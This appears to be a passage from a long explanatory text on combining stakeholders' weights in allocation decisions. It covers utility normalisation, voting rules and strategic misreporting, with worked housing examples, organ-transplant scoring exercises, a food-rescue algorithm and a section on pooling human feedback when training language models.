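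Many economists followed Lionel Robbins, who argued in the 1930s that comparing different people's satisfaction has no scientific meaning. Harsanyi replied that people's tastes differ for reasons, such as their genes, education and experience. If we knew the psychological laws involved, we could work out how much satisfaction a given person would get from a given situation. We understand these laws poorly and often make mistakes, but a judgement that may be mistaken still has a meaning. Harsanyi admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as whether admirers of very obscure art really enjoy it or deceive themselves.

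In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng proposes measuring happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that, by this measure, people who notice finer differences would gain more from the same rise in income.

If well-being had a common scale, impartiality would settle the group weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if swapping two people's levels of well-being never makes an outcome better or worse, everyone's utility must count equally. But a housing office has no such scale, and its landlord may be a company, which has no happiness to measure. Designers therefore usually rely on *normalisation*, a formal rule that puts everyone's utilities on the same numerical scale.

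### Range, variance and sum-to-one

*Range normalisation* gives each person's worst option 0 and their best option 1. For the caseworkers, A becomes 1, B becomes 0, and C becomes (0.50 − 0.37) / (0.76 − 0.37) = 0.33. *Variance normalisation* scales the utilities so that they have the same variance for everyone. *Sum-to-one normalisation* scales them so that each person's utilities add to 1. One version first sets each person's worst option to 0.

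| Scale | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | **1.56** | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Range | 1.00 | 1.43 | **1.57** |
| Variance (each group's mean set to 0) | −0.80 | 0.19 | **0.60** |
| Sum-to-one, worst option set to 0 | 0.75 | 1.11 | **1.14** |
| Sum-to-one, zero point unchanged | **1.02** | 0.98 | 1.00 |

C does well when range normalisation stretches the landlord's utilities. These differ by only 0.14 across the three households, compared with 0.39 for the caseworkers, so normalisation multiplies the landlord's utilities by 7.1 and the caseworkers' by 2.6. The office would get the same ranking by leaving the utilities alone and giving the landlord 52% of the group weight. In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) describe a general framework for decisions with several stakeholders and assume "without loss of generality" that everyone's scores run from 0 to 1.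 Rescaling the scores this way doesn't change any one stakeholder's preferences, but it determines how much each stakeholder counts when the scores are added.

*Relative utilitarianism* adds people's utilities after range normalisation. Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved in *Relative Utilitarianism* that this is the only rule that satisfies a weakened version of the conditions in Arrow's theorem (discussed below). Karni and Weymark (2024) derive the same rule by adding an axiom of impartiality to Harsanyi's premises. The axiom applies when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent.

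In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord argue tentatively for variance normalisation because it gives everyone an "equal say". They wrote mainly about people who are unsure which moral theory is right, but the same problem arises for people who disagree. They define an equal say in two ways. Variance normalisation follows from reasonable assumptions under both definitions, and range normalisation under only one. In the forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, someone who worked with them on the question describes that work as having failed "in a certain sense".

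Aziz's *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* defends sum-to-one normalisation by comparing it to voting, where each person has one vote and can divide it among the options. Sen argued in 1970 that range normalisation isn't the only choice that seems fair, and gave as an example the version of sum-to-one that sets the worst option to 0.

The three normalisations can give different results when, for example, ten households are candidates for one flat. One stakeholder wants a particular household to get it and is indifferent among the other nine. Another is equally happy with any of five households and equally unhappy with the rest. Under range normalisation, getting what they want counts the same for both. Under variance normalisation, it counts 1.7 times as much for the stakeholder with a single favourite, and under sum-to-one, five times as much. Someone who thinks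 flexible people should not lose influence will prefer range, while someone who thinks the flexible stakeholder's preferences already affect more of the comparisons between households may prefer variance.

### Which options set the scale

The original utilities are already normalised. Because each group's weights add up to 1, a household with top scores on everything would have a utility of 1 for every group, and one with bottom scores would have 0. Adding the original utilities is therefore equivalent to range normalisation over every conceivable household. The "Range" row in the table normalises over only the three households that applied. Whether A or C wins depends on which of these two sets of households is used.

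Using only the current options makes the result unstable. Suppose household D applies, with scores of 0.3 on urgency, 0.3 on waiting and 0 on fit. All three groups rank D last. But D's low score with the landlord widens the landlord's range from 0.14 to 0.38, which shrinks the differences between the other households in the landlord's rescaled scores. The totals become 2.04 for A, 1.99 for B and 2.02 for C, so A now gets the flat. Variance normalisation also switches from C to A.

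Range normalisation can produce cycles. When there are only two options, it gives each person's preferred option 1 and the other 0, so adding the numbers is a majority vote. If three people rank the households A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalisation of this type that uses only the current options can produce cycles. They recommend basing the scale on all the sets of options the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each set is. A housing office could do this using its past applications.

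Averaging people's weights also requires choosing how to scale them. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average of (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5) is (0.75, 0.25). Some algorithms instead scale each person's weights to unit length, so that their squares add up to 1. The second person's weights then become (0.71, 0.71), and the average is (0.85, 0.35), or about (0.71, 0.29) when rescaled to add up to 1. Scaling to unit length gives more influence to people who spread their weight over several attributes. It is equivalent to variance normalisation if the attributes vary equally and independently across cases.

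Zilberstein and colleagues use two scales in their algorithm, one where each person's weights add up to 1 and one where each person's weight vector has unit length. They call the scales equivalent, which is true for one person but not when averaging across people. They averaged their 26 respondents' weights on the first scale. On the second, a respondent who cared equally about all six outcomes would have counted almost two and a half times as much, relative to one who cared about a single outcome. They defend the average partly because it maximises total welfare, but it does so only on the scale they chose.

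### Rules other than the sum

The office can also change the rule. In the table, u is a group's utility for a household, m is its utility for its favourite household, and d is its utility if the groups reach no agreement. For now, d is 0 for every group.

| Rule | What it maximises | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | u₁ + u₂ + u₃ | **1.56** | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Maximin | the lowest of u₁, u₂ and u₃ | 0.36 | 0.37 | **0.50** |
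| Nash product | (u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × (u₃ − d₃) | 0.120 | 0.107 | **0.125** |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | the lowest of the three groups' (u − d) / (m − d) | 0.64 | 0.49 | **0.66** |
| Borda | households ranked lower, added over the groups | 2 | 3 | **4** |

A has the highest sum because the caseworkers gain 0.26 if A gets the flat instead of C, while the applicants lose 0.06 and the landlord loses 0.14. *Maximin* depends only on the utility of the least satisfied group, so the size of the caseworkers' gain has no effect. The result can be extreme. If another household had a utility of 0.95 for the caseworkers and the applicants but 0.49 for the landlord, maximin would still select C, because the landlord's utility is 0.01 higher with C.

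The *Nash product* is a compromise between the two. It rewards high totals but penalises low utility for any one group. It also avoids the problem of units, since doubling the landlord's utilities doubles every product and leaves the ranking unchanged. Aziz notes this advantage and mentions that Spliddit, a website that helps people divide goods fairly, uses a method based on the Nash product.

The zero point still matters. The natural choice for d is what happens if the groups can't agree, such as the flat staying empty. If an empty flat has a utility of −0.2 for every group, the product is 0.344 for A and 0.343 for C, so A wins. The office avoids comparing units but still has to decide how bad an empty flat is for each group.

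The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule is designed to give each group the same share of its greatest possible gain, which usually requires a lottery. Suppose d is each group's utility for its least favourite household. A draw with chances of about 35% for A, 37% for B and 28% for C then gives every group 44% of its possible gain. If the office has to pick one household without a draw, C is still the best choice, but the applicants get only 24% of their possible gain.

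The *Borda count* uses only rankings. C gets two points from the landlord and one from each of the other two groups, who rank it second. Nobody has to compare utilities, but a group with an overwhelming preference has no more influence than one that barely cares.

C wins under four of the five rules, but these four results are not independent evidence for C, because all four rules favour options that no group dislikes very much and C scores 0.5 on everything. A defender of the sum could say that the caseworkers have more at stake and that the other rules leave this out.

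### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of modest demands. With three or more options, suppose a method produces a consistent collective ranking from any set of individual rankings, and meets two conditions:

- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*).

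Arrow's theorem is that one person must then be a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Majority voting meets both conditions but can produce cycles, so it does not always give a consistent ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking but violates independence. If two more households apply and every group ranks both of them just below B, the scores become 4 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C. B now gets the flat, although no group has changed how it ranks B against C.

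Asking for utilities instead of rankings does not help by itself. If each person's scale is arbitrary, their utilities for two options can always be rescaled to 1 and 0, which leaves only the order. Learning how strongly someone prefers one option to another requires comparing both with something else. Dhillon and Mertens open their article with a quotation to the effect that if comparisons between people rest only on their preferences, independence must be given up. They drop the part of independence that stops the collective ranking from responding to how strongly people feel. That is why household D could change the result under range normalisation.

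The problem disappears if utilities are comparable between people. If the office adds utilities on a fixed scale, it can rank A and C without looking at any other household, it respects unanimous preferences, and nobody is a dictator. Maximin also meets these conditions if utility levels are comparable, apart from some ties. But fixing the scale requires a judgement about how much each group's gains count, which cannot be derived from the groups' preferences.

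### Averages that match nobody

None of the three groups holds the average weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. The average may still be a reasonable compromise, as £50 may be between someone who wants to spend £100 and someone who wants to spend nothing. But it is misleading to present the average as what stakeholders think. The heart transplant survey's figures for hard-to-match patients would be about the same if 24 respondents had given these patients a weight of 0.05 and two had given them 0.65. Nobody would then hold a view close to the average of 0.10.

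Taking medians does not solve this. The median weights across the three groups are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to only 0.6. Rescaling them to add up to 1 gives urgency a weight of 0.5, although two of the three groups wanted 0.3 or less.

The problem is worse if people mean different things by the same attribute. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, describe two people who both consider security the most important value, but one wants citizens to own guns for protection and the other wants strict gun control. Averaging their weights puts security first, but averaging their ideas of security may produce one that suits neither of them. Abia and colleagues recommend merging interpretations only if the differences between them are slight. Similarly, some people in the kidney interviews saw waiting time as a sign of suffering, while others saw it as a place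 in a queue.

A system can also keep everyone's weights separate and combine the verdicts they produce on each case. In *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems*, Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé (2022) study software that learns a model of each voter's preferences and holds a simulated vote on each decision. They prove that many well-known voting rules choose the same winners if the preferences are regular enough, so a designer would not have to defend one rule against the others. For majority-based rules, though, "regular enough" means that there are no cycles, so the result does not cover cases with cycles, where the choice of rule is hardest.

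### Pooled feedback on AI models

Developers of language models face this problem on a large scale, because many of them train a model on people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual method pools all the choices and fits one Bradley–Terry score, or *reward*, to each response, as if a single person had made every choice. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued that developers should use voting theory to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

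The usual method is already a kind of voting rule. If people compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank the options by how many comparisons each one wins, which is the Borda ranking. Among the three households, C wins 4 comparisons, B wins 3 and A wins 2. The training data do not record that the caseworkers' preference for A was stronger than the other groups' objections.

*Distortion* measures how much total utility this can lose. It is the highest achievable total divided by the total that a rule achieves, in the worst case. Suppose 51 people slightly prefer option X, with utilities of 0.51 for X and 0.49 for Y, while 49 people have utilities of 0 for X and 1 for Y. The majority chooses X, which gives a total utility of 26, although Y would give 74. With two options and each person's utilities summing to one, the ratio can approach 3 but not exceed it. Without normalisation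 it has no limit, because the 49 people's utilities for Y could be arbitrarily large. Aziz concedes that researchers assume normalised utilities partly because they could not prove useful guarantees otherwise.

Aziz also offers a guarantee that doesn't require comparing utilities between people. If an outcome achieves 90% of the highest possible total on a normalised scale, no alternative could raise every person's utility by more than about 11%, however one rescales each person's utilities. This is useful but weak, because in the housing example no alternative to A, B or C is better for every group, so the office can't use the guarantee to choose between them.

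In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang apply the idea of distortion to language models, assuming that each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model. The usual training methods can have far higher distortion than a method that looks for a model whose answers would not lose a majority vote to any other model's. In some settings, the distortion of the usual methods has no upper limit. These are worst cases, and real users may disagree less.

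Pooling can also override a unanimous preference. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) considers rewards that are weighted sums of an answer's features. A single reward of this kind, fitted to everyone's choices at once, can rank answer B above answer A even when everyone prefers A. Estimating each person's weights separately and then averaging them prevents this, because if every person's weighted sum is higher for A, the average is higher too. But averaging requires enough choices from each person to estimate their weights, and those weights must still be put on a common scale.

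## Deciding which groups count and how much

Once every group's weights are on a common scale, the housing office still has to decide how much each group counts. Any of the three groups gets its favourite household with 60% of the total weight, and half is enough too. If the caseworkers get half and the other two groups a quarter each, household A comes to

0.5 × 0.76 + 0.25 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.58

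and wins. The table gives the totals for all three ways of handing out the half.

| Group with half the weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | **0.580** | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| Applicants | 0.500 | **0.543** | 0.500 |
| Landlord | 0.480 | 0.475 | **0.500** |

No group needs half the weight to decide who gets the flat. With a third each, the flat goes to A. B wins once the applicants have 40%, and C wins once the landlord has 42%, if the other two groups share the rest equally in each case.

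The office can give the flat to B without saying that applicants matter more, by listing families and single applicants as separate groups and treating all four groups equally. If both kinds of applicant want the same weights, together they now hold half of the total.

### Who answered the lung exercise

The US transplant network had to choose between such ways of counting in 2020, after it used AHP to ask people how to weight six attributes for the lung score. The 196 participants selected themselves. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports on a similar exercise for kidneys with 431 participants. The last column of the table shows each group's share if all six groups count equally.

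| Group | Lungs, 2020 | Kidneys, 2022 | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 44% | 65% | 17% |
| Patients, donors and their families | 31% | 10% | 17% |
| Organ procurement staff | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 7% | 11% | 17% |
| General public and other | 5% | 1% | 17% |
| Tissue-typing laboratory staff | 4% | 6% | 17% |

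According to OPTN minutes, 67% of the patient group in the lung exercise were transplant recipients or their relatives, and only 17%, about ten people, were waiting for an organ or related to someone who was. Many lived around Washington, D.C., because a committee member from that area had encouraged several patients to take part. The average participant spent eight minutes on the exercise, or about half a minute on each of its 16 comparisons.

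Alcorn presented the results both with every participant counting equally and with every group counting equally. Counting participants equally favours hospital staff because more of them signed up. Counting groups equally raises the professionals' combined share of the total weight from 64% to 67%, because they make up four of the six groups, and lowers the patients' share from 31% to 17%. It also makes one laboratory worker count as much as eleven hospital professionals.

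The choice matters because the groups disagreed about whether to favour the most urgent patients or those likely to live longest after a transplant. The old lung score gave urgency 67% of the combined weight on these two attributes. The general public gave it 36%, hospital professionals 56%, and the network's own lung committee about 75%. Averaging only the public and the hospital professionals gives urgency 54% if every person counts equally and 46% if the two groups count equally.

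Some of this disagreement may come from the question's time frame. The question covered survival in the first year after a transplant, but many participants commented on survival over a longer period. Committee members said they had answered for one year, which nearly all recipients survive, and would have answered differently for a longer period.

Organ procurement staff, who arrange donations and get the organs to hospitals, ranked priority for past living donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last. The staff may have been thinking of kidneys, since someone who donates one can later need one, but a committee member found it hard to see why having donated a kidney should help anyone get a lung. The committee's vice chair added that many donors on the network's Patient Affairs Committee felt uncomfortable about going ahead of more urgent patients, according to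 OPTN. Counting groups equally nearly doubles the influence of procurement staff, who ranked the bonus first but are not the group that would receive it.

### From the answers to the adopted weights

The participants' answers did not bind the lung committee. Network staff told its members that the exercise was not a formal opinion survey and that informed participants mattered more than a large sample. In October 2020 the members went through the comparisons one by one, took informal polls, and then repeated the exercise themselves.

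Some of the results surprised the committee members. According to OPTN, several had tried to weight urgency and survival equally, but the combined answers gave urgency 2.2 times as much weight. The weight on placement efficiency fell from 9% to 6%, although members had just raised concerns in the meeting about flights and the costs for small hospitals. One member said the committee probably did not want a weight that low. The weight for patients under 18 rose to 31%, enough to rank a child 5,000 nautical miles away ahead of an adult in the donor's own hospital.

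| Attribute | Public exercise, groups equal | Committee, November 2020 | Adopted, December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| Candidate biology | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Under 18 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| Prior living donor | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 6 | 10 |

(The public's figures add up to 98 because of rounding.)

The committee got from the weights in the middle column to those in the last one mainly through simulations. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes two rounds. The first compared four deliberately different sets of weights. Two were close to the committee's own answers, one put 40% on efficiency, and one put 40% on candidate biology, which covers blood type, antibodies and height. Researchers at MIT then used machine learning to explore the trade-offs and found, for example,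 that a weight above 30% for children would not help them further. For the second round, the committee fixed the weights for biology, children and past donors at 15%, 20% and 5%, and varied only efficiency and the balance between urgency and survival.

The committee chose equal weights for urgency and survival, as the public had on average, and 10% for efficiency. This was a concession, because the members' own answers had favoured urgency by more than two to one. In simulations by Valapour and colleagues, 260 people died on the waiting list with equal weights and 231 with twice as much weight on urgency, compared with 435 under the old rules. However, equal weights gave more transplants to the patients with the best expected survival than the heavier weight on urgency did. The committee also extended the survival measure from one year to five because some participants had complained that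 one year was too short.

Public responses had less influence on other weights. The committee considered giving urgency and survival a combined weight of 40, 45 or 50%, a range that Miller and Alcorn describe as in line with the community's responses. Counting each group equally, the average response was about 37%, lower than all three options, though individual groups may well have gone that high. In an informal poll, ten of fifteen committee members wanted to remove the priority for past living donors. Staff suggested keeping it because the vote was not unanimous, and it stayed in the policy with a weight of 5. The Board approved the policy on 6 December 2021 (OPTN, 2021).

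### The kidney exercise

For kidneys, the network replaced abstract attributes with short descriptions of patients. It described "candidate biology" as "an extremely (biologically) difficult to match candidate" and waiting time as a candidate who had waited perhaps 10 to 15 years. Participants put a patient who can no longer have dialysis first and a patient close to the donor hospital last.

The new wording describes the top of each scale but usually not the bottom. The network noticed this for distance and, four days after opening the exercise, added that the other candidate was very far away and that the kidney would need a very long flight. People who answered earlier saw a slightly different question. Profiles can also overlap. One participant, asked to choose between a child and a patient for whom the kidney should last especially long, objected that a child would be expected to live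 longer anyway.

About four respondents (1%) belonged to the general public or "other". If all six groups count equally, these four together have as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals, and one of them could noticeably shift the overall average by changing an answer. Reweighting to correct for the group's small size can't make four volunteers representative of the public.

The network has not turned these answers into a kidney score. It was also planning scores for livers and hearts. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) explains that the agency directed the network to pause developing such policies until it had dealt with organs going to people out of turn. The committees that would do the work have also had less support. The contract for that support ended in December 2025, and HRSA was still looking for a new contractor in June 2026.

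### A food charity that asked its stakeholders

The organ network asked people about attributes but decided the group weights itself. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe a project that asked stakeholders about both. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff matched donations to recipients by hand, each handling more than 100 on a busy day. 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, and the charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much further.

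The 23 participants came from the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each first made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients, based on factors such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation. Lee and colleagues fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices. Participants who continued then wrote down their own scoring rules, and many answered another 50 to 100 questions to update the fitted model.

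At the end, 15 people compared two models of their own preferences, one fitted to their choices and one built from rules they wrote, without knowing which was which. Ten said the fitted model represented them better, and five picked their own rules. One of the five trusted his rules even though they predicted 76% of his answers on new cases, compared with 90% for the fitted model. He thought a policy should come from principles, not from reactions to individual cases. A staff member found that she focused on travel time when choosing between recipients but on poverty and income when writing rules.

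For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, so Lee and colleagues averaged their suggestions to divide 100 votes among the groups.

| Group | Votes | Participants | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | 3 | 15.3 |
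| Recipient organisations | 24 | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |

Participants gave the staff the most votes because they run the service and know all of it. They gave donors the fewest because donors have no further part in the process once the food has left their building, and the donors agreed. Lee and colleagues still had to decide how much each participant's opinion about the votes should count, and they took a simple average. That choice hardly mattered here, since 13 of 15 people put the staff first, but it would matter a great deal in a group that disagreed about how to divide the votes.

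Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the recipient organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median distance would have fallen from 6.15 to 5.5 miles, and more food would have gone to poorer areas. These are good results, but the algorithm was compared with the decisions of busy staff, who tended to remember whichever organisations they had helped recently. A formula written by one sensible employee might have done as well. Lee and colleagues also did not test other divisions of the votes, so their results can't show whether giving the staff 46% was better than giving them 25%.

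Some newer work does not address group weights. The 2026 survey on heart transplants counted all its respondents equally and treated none as representing a group.

### Reasons for giving a group more weight

Counting every person equally is the easiest rule to defend, but it requires deciding which people to count. If the housing office hears from 200 applicants, ten caseworkers and one landlord, the applicants have 95% of the weight and B gets the flat. If only five applicants fill in the form, the caseworkers have the majority and A gets it. A fairer version would weight the replies to represent everyone the system affects, including people who didn't reply. The transplant network could have done this for patients, since it knows who is on the waiting list.

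Giving every group equal weight keeps large groups from outweighing small ones. This makes sense when each group contributes different knowledge or interests, as tissue-typing laboratories do for patients with many antibodies. But the result depends on who draws up the list of groups, as the split between families and single applicants showed. A list with four kinds of professional and one kind of patient is hard to call neutral, because it gives professionals four-fifths of the weight.

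Many people would give more weight to those with more at stake. An applicant may live in the flat for twenty years, while the caseworker moves on to the next case. If the utilities already measure how much each group gains or loses, a higher group weight counts the same stake twice. Range normalisation, which makes everyone's best and worst outcomes equally far apart, removes the differences in stakes. A group weight can restore them, but to set it the office has to make the interpersonal comparison that normalisation was meant to avoid.

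The food charity's stakeholders said they favoured its staff because of their expertise. Expertise is a good reason to trust someone's forecasts. A dispatcher knows better than a donor whether volunteers will drive for half an hour, but that doesn't make the dispatcher a better judge of whether need should come before distance. Experts can also be wrong about the facts. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about travel time and was surprised to see that many of their models did not give it the most weight.

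Defenders of expert weighting can point to the lung exercise, where many participants seem to have had a different survival measure in mind from the one in the question. But the network could have given participants the information instead of giving the experts more weight. The committee changed its mind about several things after seeing how many miles of travel its weights would trade for a day of survival, while the 196 participants did not see these figures before they answered.

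A legal duty usually limits the result rather than increasing anyone's share of the votes. US law on organ transplants requires the network to consider the unique needs of children, so the network could not have ignored those needs even if every participant had asked it to. A landlord might also have a legal right to refuse a household that is too large for the flat. The office should then remove that household from the list rather than raise the landlord's group weight, because a higher weight would also give the landlord more influence over urgency and waiting time.

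These reasons can conflict in a single case. Counting people equally or by their stake would probably give the flat to B, while counting groups equally or deferring to the caseworkers' experience would give it to A. An office that picks its reason after seeing the totals can therefore justify more than one result.

### People in two groups and people in none

Larkin notes that a hospital professional may also be a transplant recipient. Such a person has the same influence under either label if everyone counts equally, but the label matters if six groups are given equal weight. In the kidney exercise, the patients' group was less than a sixth of the size of the hospital group, so a nurse with a transplanted kidney would count 6.5 times as much by signing up as a patient. The network could avoid this by counting the nurse as half a member of each group, but that wouldn't settle whether someone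 who has worked in a transplant hospital for twenty years can speak for patients who have not.

Some of the people most affected are not represented by a group of their own. The food charity's project did not include the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that the charity had no contact details for them and that most did not know how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. This was practical, and those staff know their clients, but they could still misjudge what clients want. At least one of the charity's own employees had misjudged what its volunteers wanted, despite knowing them. Lee and colleagues planned to include clients in later work, after teaching them how the service operates.

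A group left out of the process can still be protected by the attributes that participants weight. Poverty and access to food raise a recipient organisation's score in the charity's system, although no client voted. Children had no group in the lung exercise either, but being under 18 received more weight than any other attribute. This protection depends on other people's goodwill and covers only the needs they think of. In its *Fall 2021 OPTN Public Comment Responses* (2021), the American Society of Transplantation worried that the network had not paid enough attention to possible harms to racial and ethnic minorities and to children.

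### Whether consultation changes the decision

Critics of consultation argue that it can make a decision look legitimate when the people in charge have already made it or remain free to ignore the answers. The lung exercise gives this criticism some support. The committee chose the six attributes before it asked anyone to weight them. Miller and Alcorn also explained the committee's simulation of a 40% weight on biology by writing to the Board that respondents had given biology about 40% and considered it the most critical factor. Alcorn's earlier report put biology at 18%, behind age and survival after transplant. This looks like a simple mistake, perhaps from adding biology and age together, but it attributed to the public a view they had not expressed.

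Consultation may also increase trust whether or not it affects decisions. The food charity's participants said that the project made them see the algorithm and the charity as fairer. Their trust had some basis, because they had seen their own models in the system, but the interviews can't show how much of that trust came from having influence and how much from being asked. One volunteer trusted the charity less afterwards, because she saw that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors she cared about most. She would not have learned this if the charity had published only the combined result.

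The lung committee did change its position, which is the best reply to the critics. It gave up its preference for urgency, moved to the equal balance that participants favoured on average, and extended the survival measure because of their comments. An organisation can make such influence easier to check by publishing each group's answers separately, as the network did. It can also say in advance which answers would change its plans, a step the network did not take.

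Stakeholders who influence the original weights may not be able to influence later changes. In 2021, the American Society of Transplantation asked how the network would involve the community in revising such a score. When the Board raised the weight on distance, the public could comment until 3 July 2026, eight weeks after the new weights had taken effect. By then, seventeen patient organisations had signed a letter of protest. The Lung Transplant Foundation reports that the transplant recipients and doctors on the lung committee had also opposed the change. The emergency procedure allows the public to comment after a change takes effect, and the Board can still consider those comments when it decides whether to make the change permanent.

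## When stakeholders gain by misstating their weights

Stakeholders can have a reason to give false answers when those answers affect the weights. In the housing example, the landlord wants urgency to have a weight of 0.2, the applicants want 0.3 and the caseworkers want 0.7. The mean is 0.4. If the caseworkers report 1.0 instead, the mean rises to 0.5, which is closer to what they want. But if the landlord and the applicants respond by reporting 0, the mean falls to 0.33, and the caseworkers are worse off than if everyone had been honest.

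Exaggeration can also change who gets the flat. The table averages the groups' weights on all three attributes. A group that exaggerates puts all its weight on its favourite attribute.

| Who exaggerates | Average weights (urgency, waiting, fit) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.40, 0.33, 0.27 | **0.52** | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Landlord | 0.33, 0.27, 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| Applicants | 0.30, 0.47, 0.23 | 0.44 | **0.60** | 0.50 |
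| All three | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.47 | **0.50** | **0.50** |

The landlord and the applicants can each get their favourite household by being the only group to exaggerate. If all three groups exaggerate, the office learns only which attribute each group puts first.

Voting has the same problem. Take any rule that picks one winner from people's rankings without using chance, where at least three options can win. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that either the same person's favourite always wins or someone can sometimes get a better result by misstating their ranking. For example, household C wins the Borda count with four points. If the applicants falsely rank C last, all three households get three points, and an office that breaks ties by waiting time would give the flat to B.

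The theorem gives no estimate of how often such chances arise. It also doesn't cover choices between two options, where no one gains by misreporting in a majority vote. Asking for numbers instead of rankings doesn't avoid the problem, because Gibbard proved a broader version that covers any kind of answer. But both versions assume that people might have any preferences at all, and that assumption is usually false for a single weight.

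### Why the median resists exaggeration

Someone who wants urgency to have a weight of 0.7 will normally prefer 0.5 to 0.4, and 0.4 to 0.3. If everyone prefers results closer to the weight they want, the office can use the median report, which is 0.3 here. The caseworkers can't raise the median by reporting 1.0, because their honest report is already above it. They could lower it by reporting less than 0.3, but they don't want a lower weight. The applicants already have the weight they want.

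Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a family of *truthful* rules, under which nobody gains by misreporting. Each rule takes the median of people's reports together with fixed reports, called *phantoms*, that the designer adds in advance. With phantoms at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the weight on urgency would be 0.33, the same weight that resulted when all the groups exaggerated.

The median encourages people to report their weights truthfully, but it ignores how far their preferred weights are from it. It stays at 0.3 whether the caseworkers want 0.35 or 1.0.

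### Several weights that must add up to 1

Taking a separate median for each attribute doesn't work when the weights must add up to 1. If three people report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every median is 0. Rescaling the medians to add up to 1 makes lying worthwhile again. For the housing groups, honest reports then give weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and household A gets the flat. If the applicants report 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 instead of their real 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights become 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, which are closer to their real weights, and household B gets the flat.

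Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2019), in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*, solve this problem for people dividing a public budget, which has the same structure. They assume that people judge a result by the sum of its distances from their own figures, and they let the phantoms move. For three people, one version adds phantoms at 0, x, 2x and 3x to the reports on every attribute. When x is 0, every median is 0. As x grows, the medians rise, and the rule stops when they add up to 1. For the three people who each care about a single attribute, this happens at x = ⅓, and every attribute gets a weight of ⅓.

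Freeman and colleagues prove that moving the phantoms does not give people a new way to manipulate the result. If the phantoms stayed still, a false report could only move each median away from what the person wants or leave it unchanged. The phantoms then shift to bring the total back to 1, and this shift can at most undo the damage.

The rule is also *proportional*. If six people want all the weight on urgency, three want it all on waiting time and one wants it all on fit, the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. But the rule can miss improvements that nobody would oppose. In one of the paper's examples, three people want (0, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.1), and the rule gives (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Weights of (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) would be closer to what the second person wants and no further from what the others want.

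Only one rule in the family never misses such improvements. It minimises the total distance between people's weights and the result, and it heavily favours majorities. If 100 people want all the weight on urgency and 99 want it all on waiting time, urgency gets all of it. A designer who uses this family therefore has to choose between proportionality and efficiency.

Brandt, Greger and colleagues proved in 2024 that no truthful rule, even outside the family, is both proportional and efficient when there are three or more attributes and people judge results by these distances. Freeman and colleagues did not know whether any truthful rule outside their family treats all people and attributes alike and never jumps when a report changes slightly. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) still lists the question as open, but *Truthful Budget Aggregation*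 (2024) constructs such a rule.

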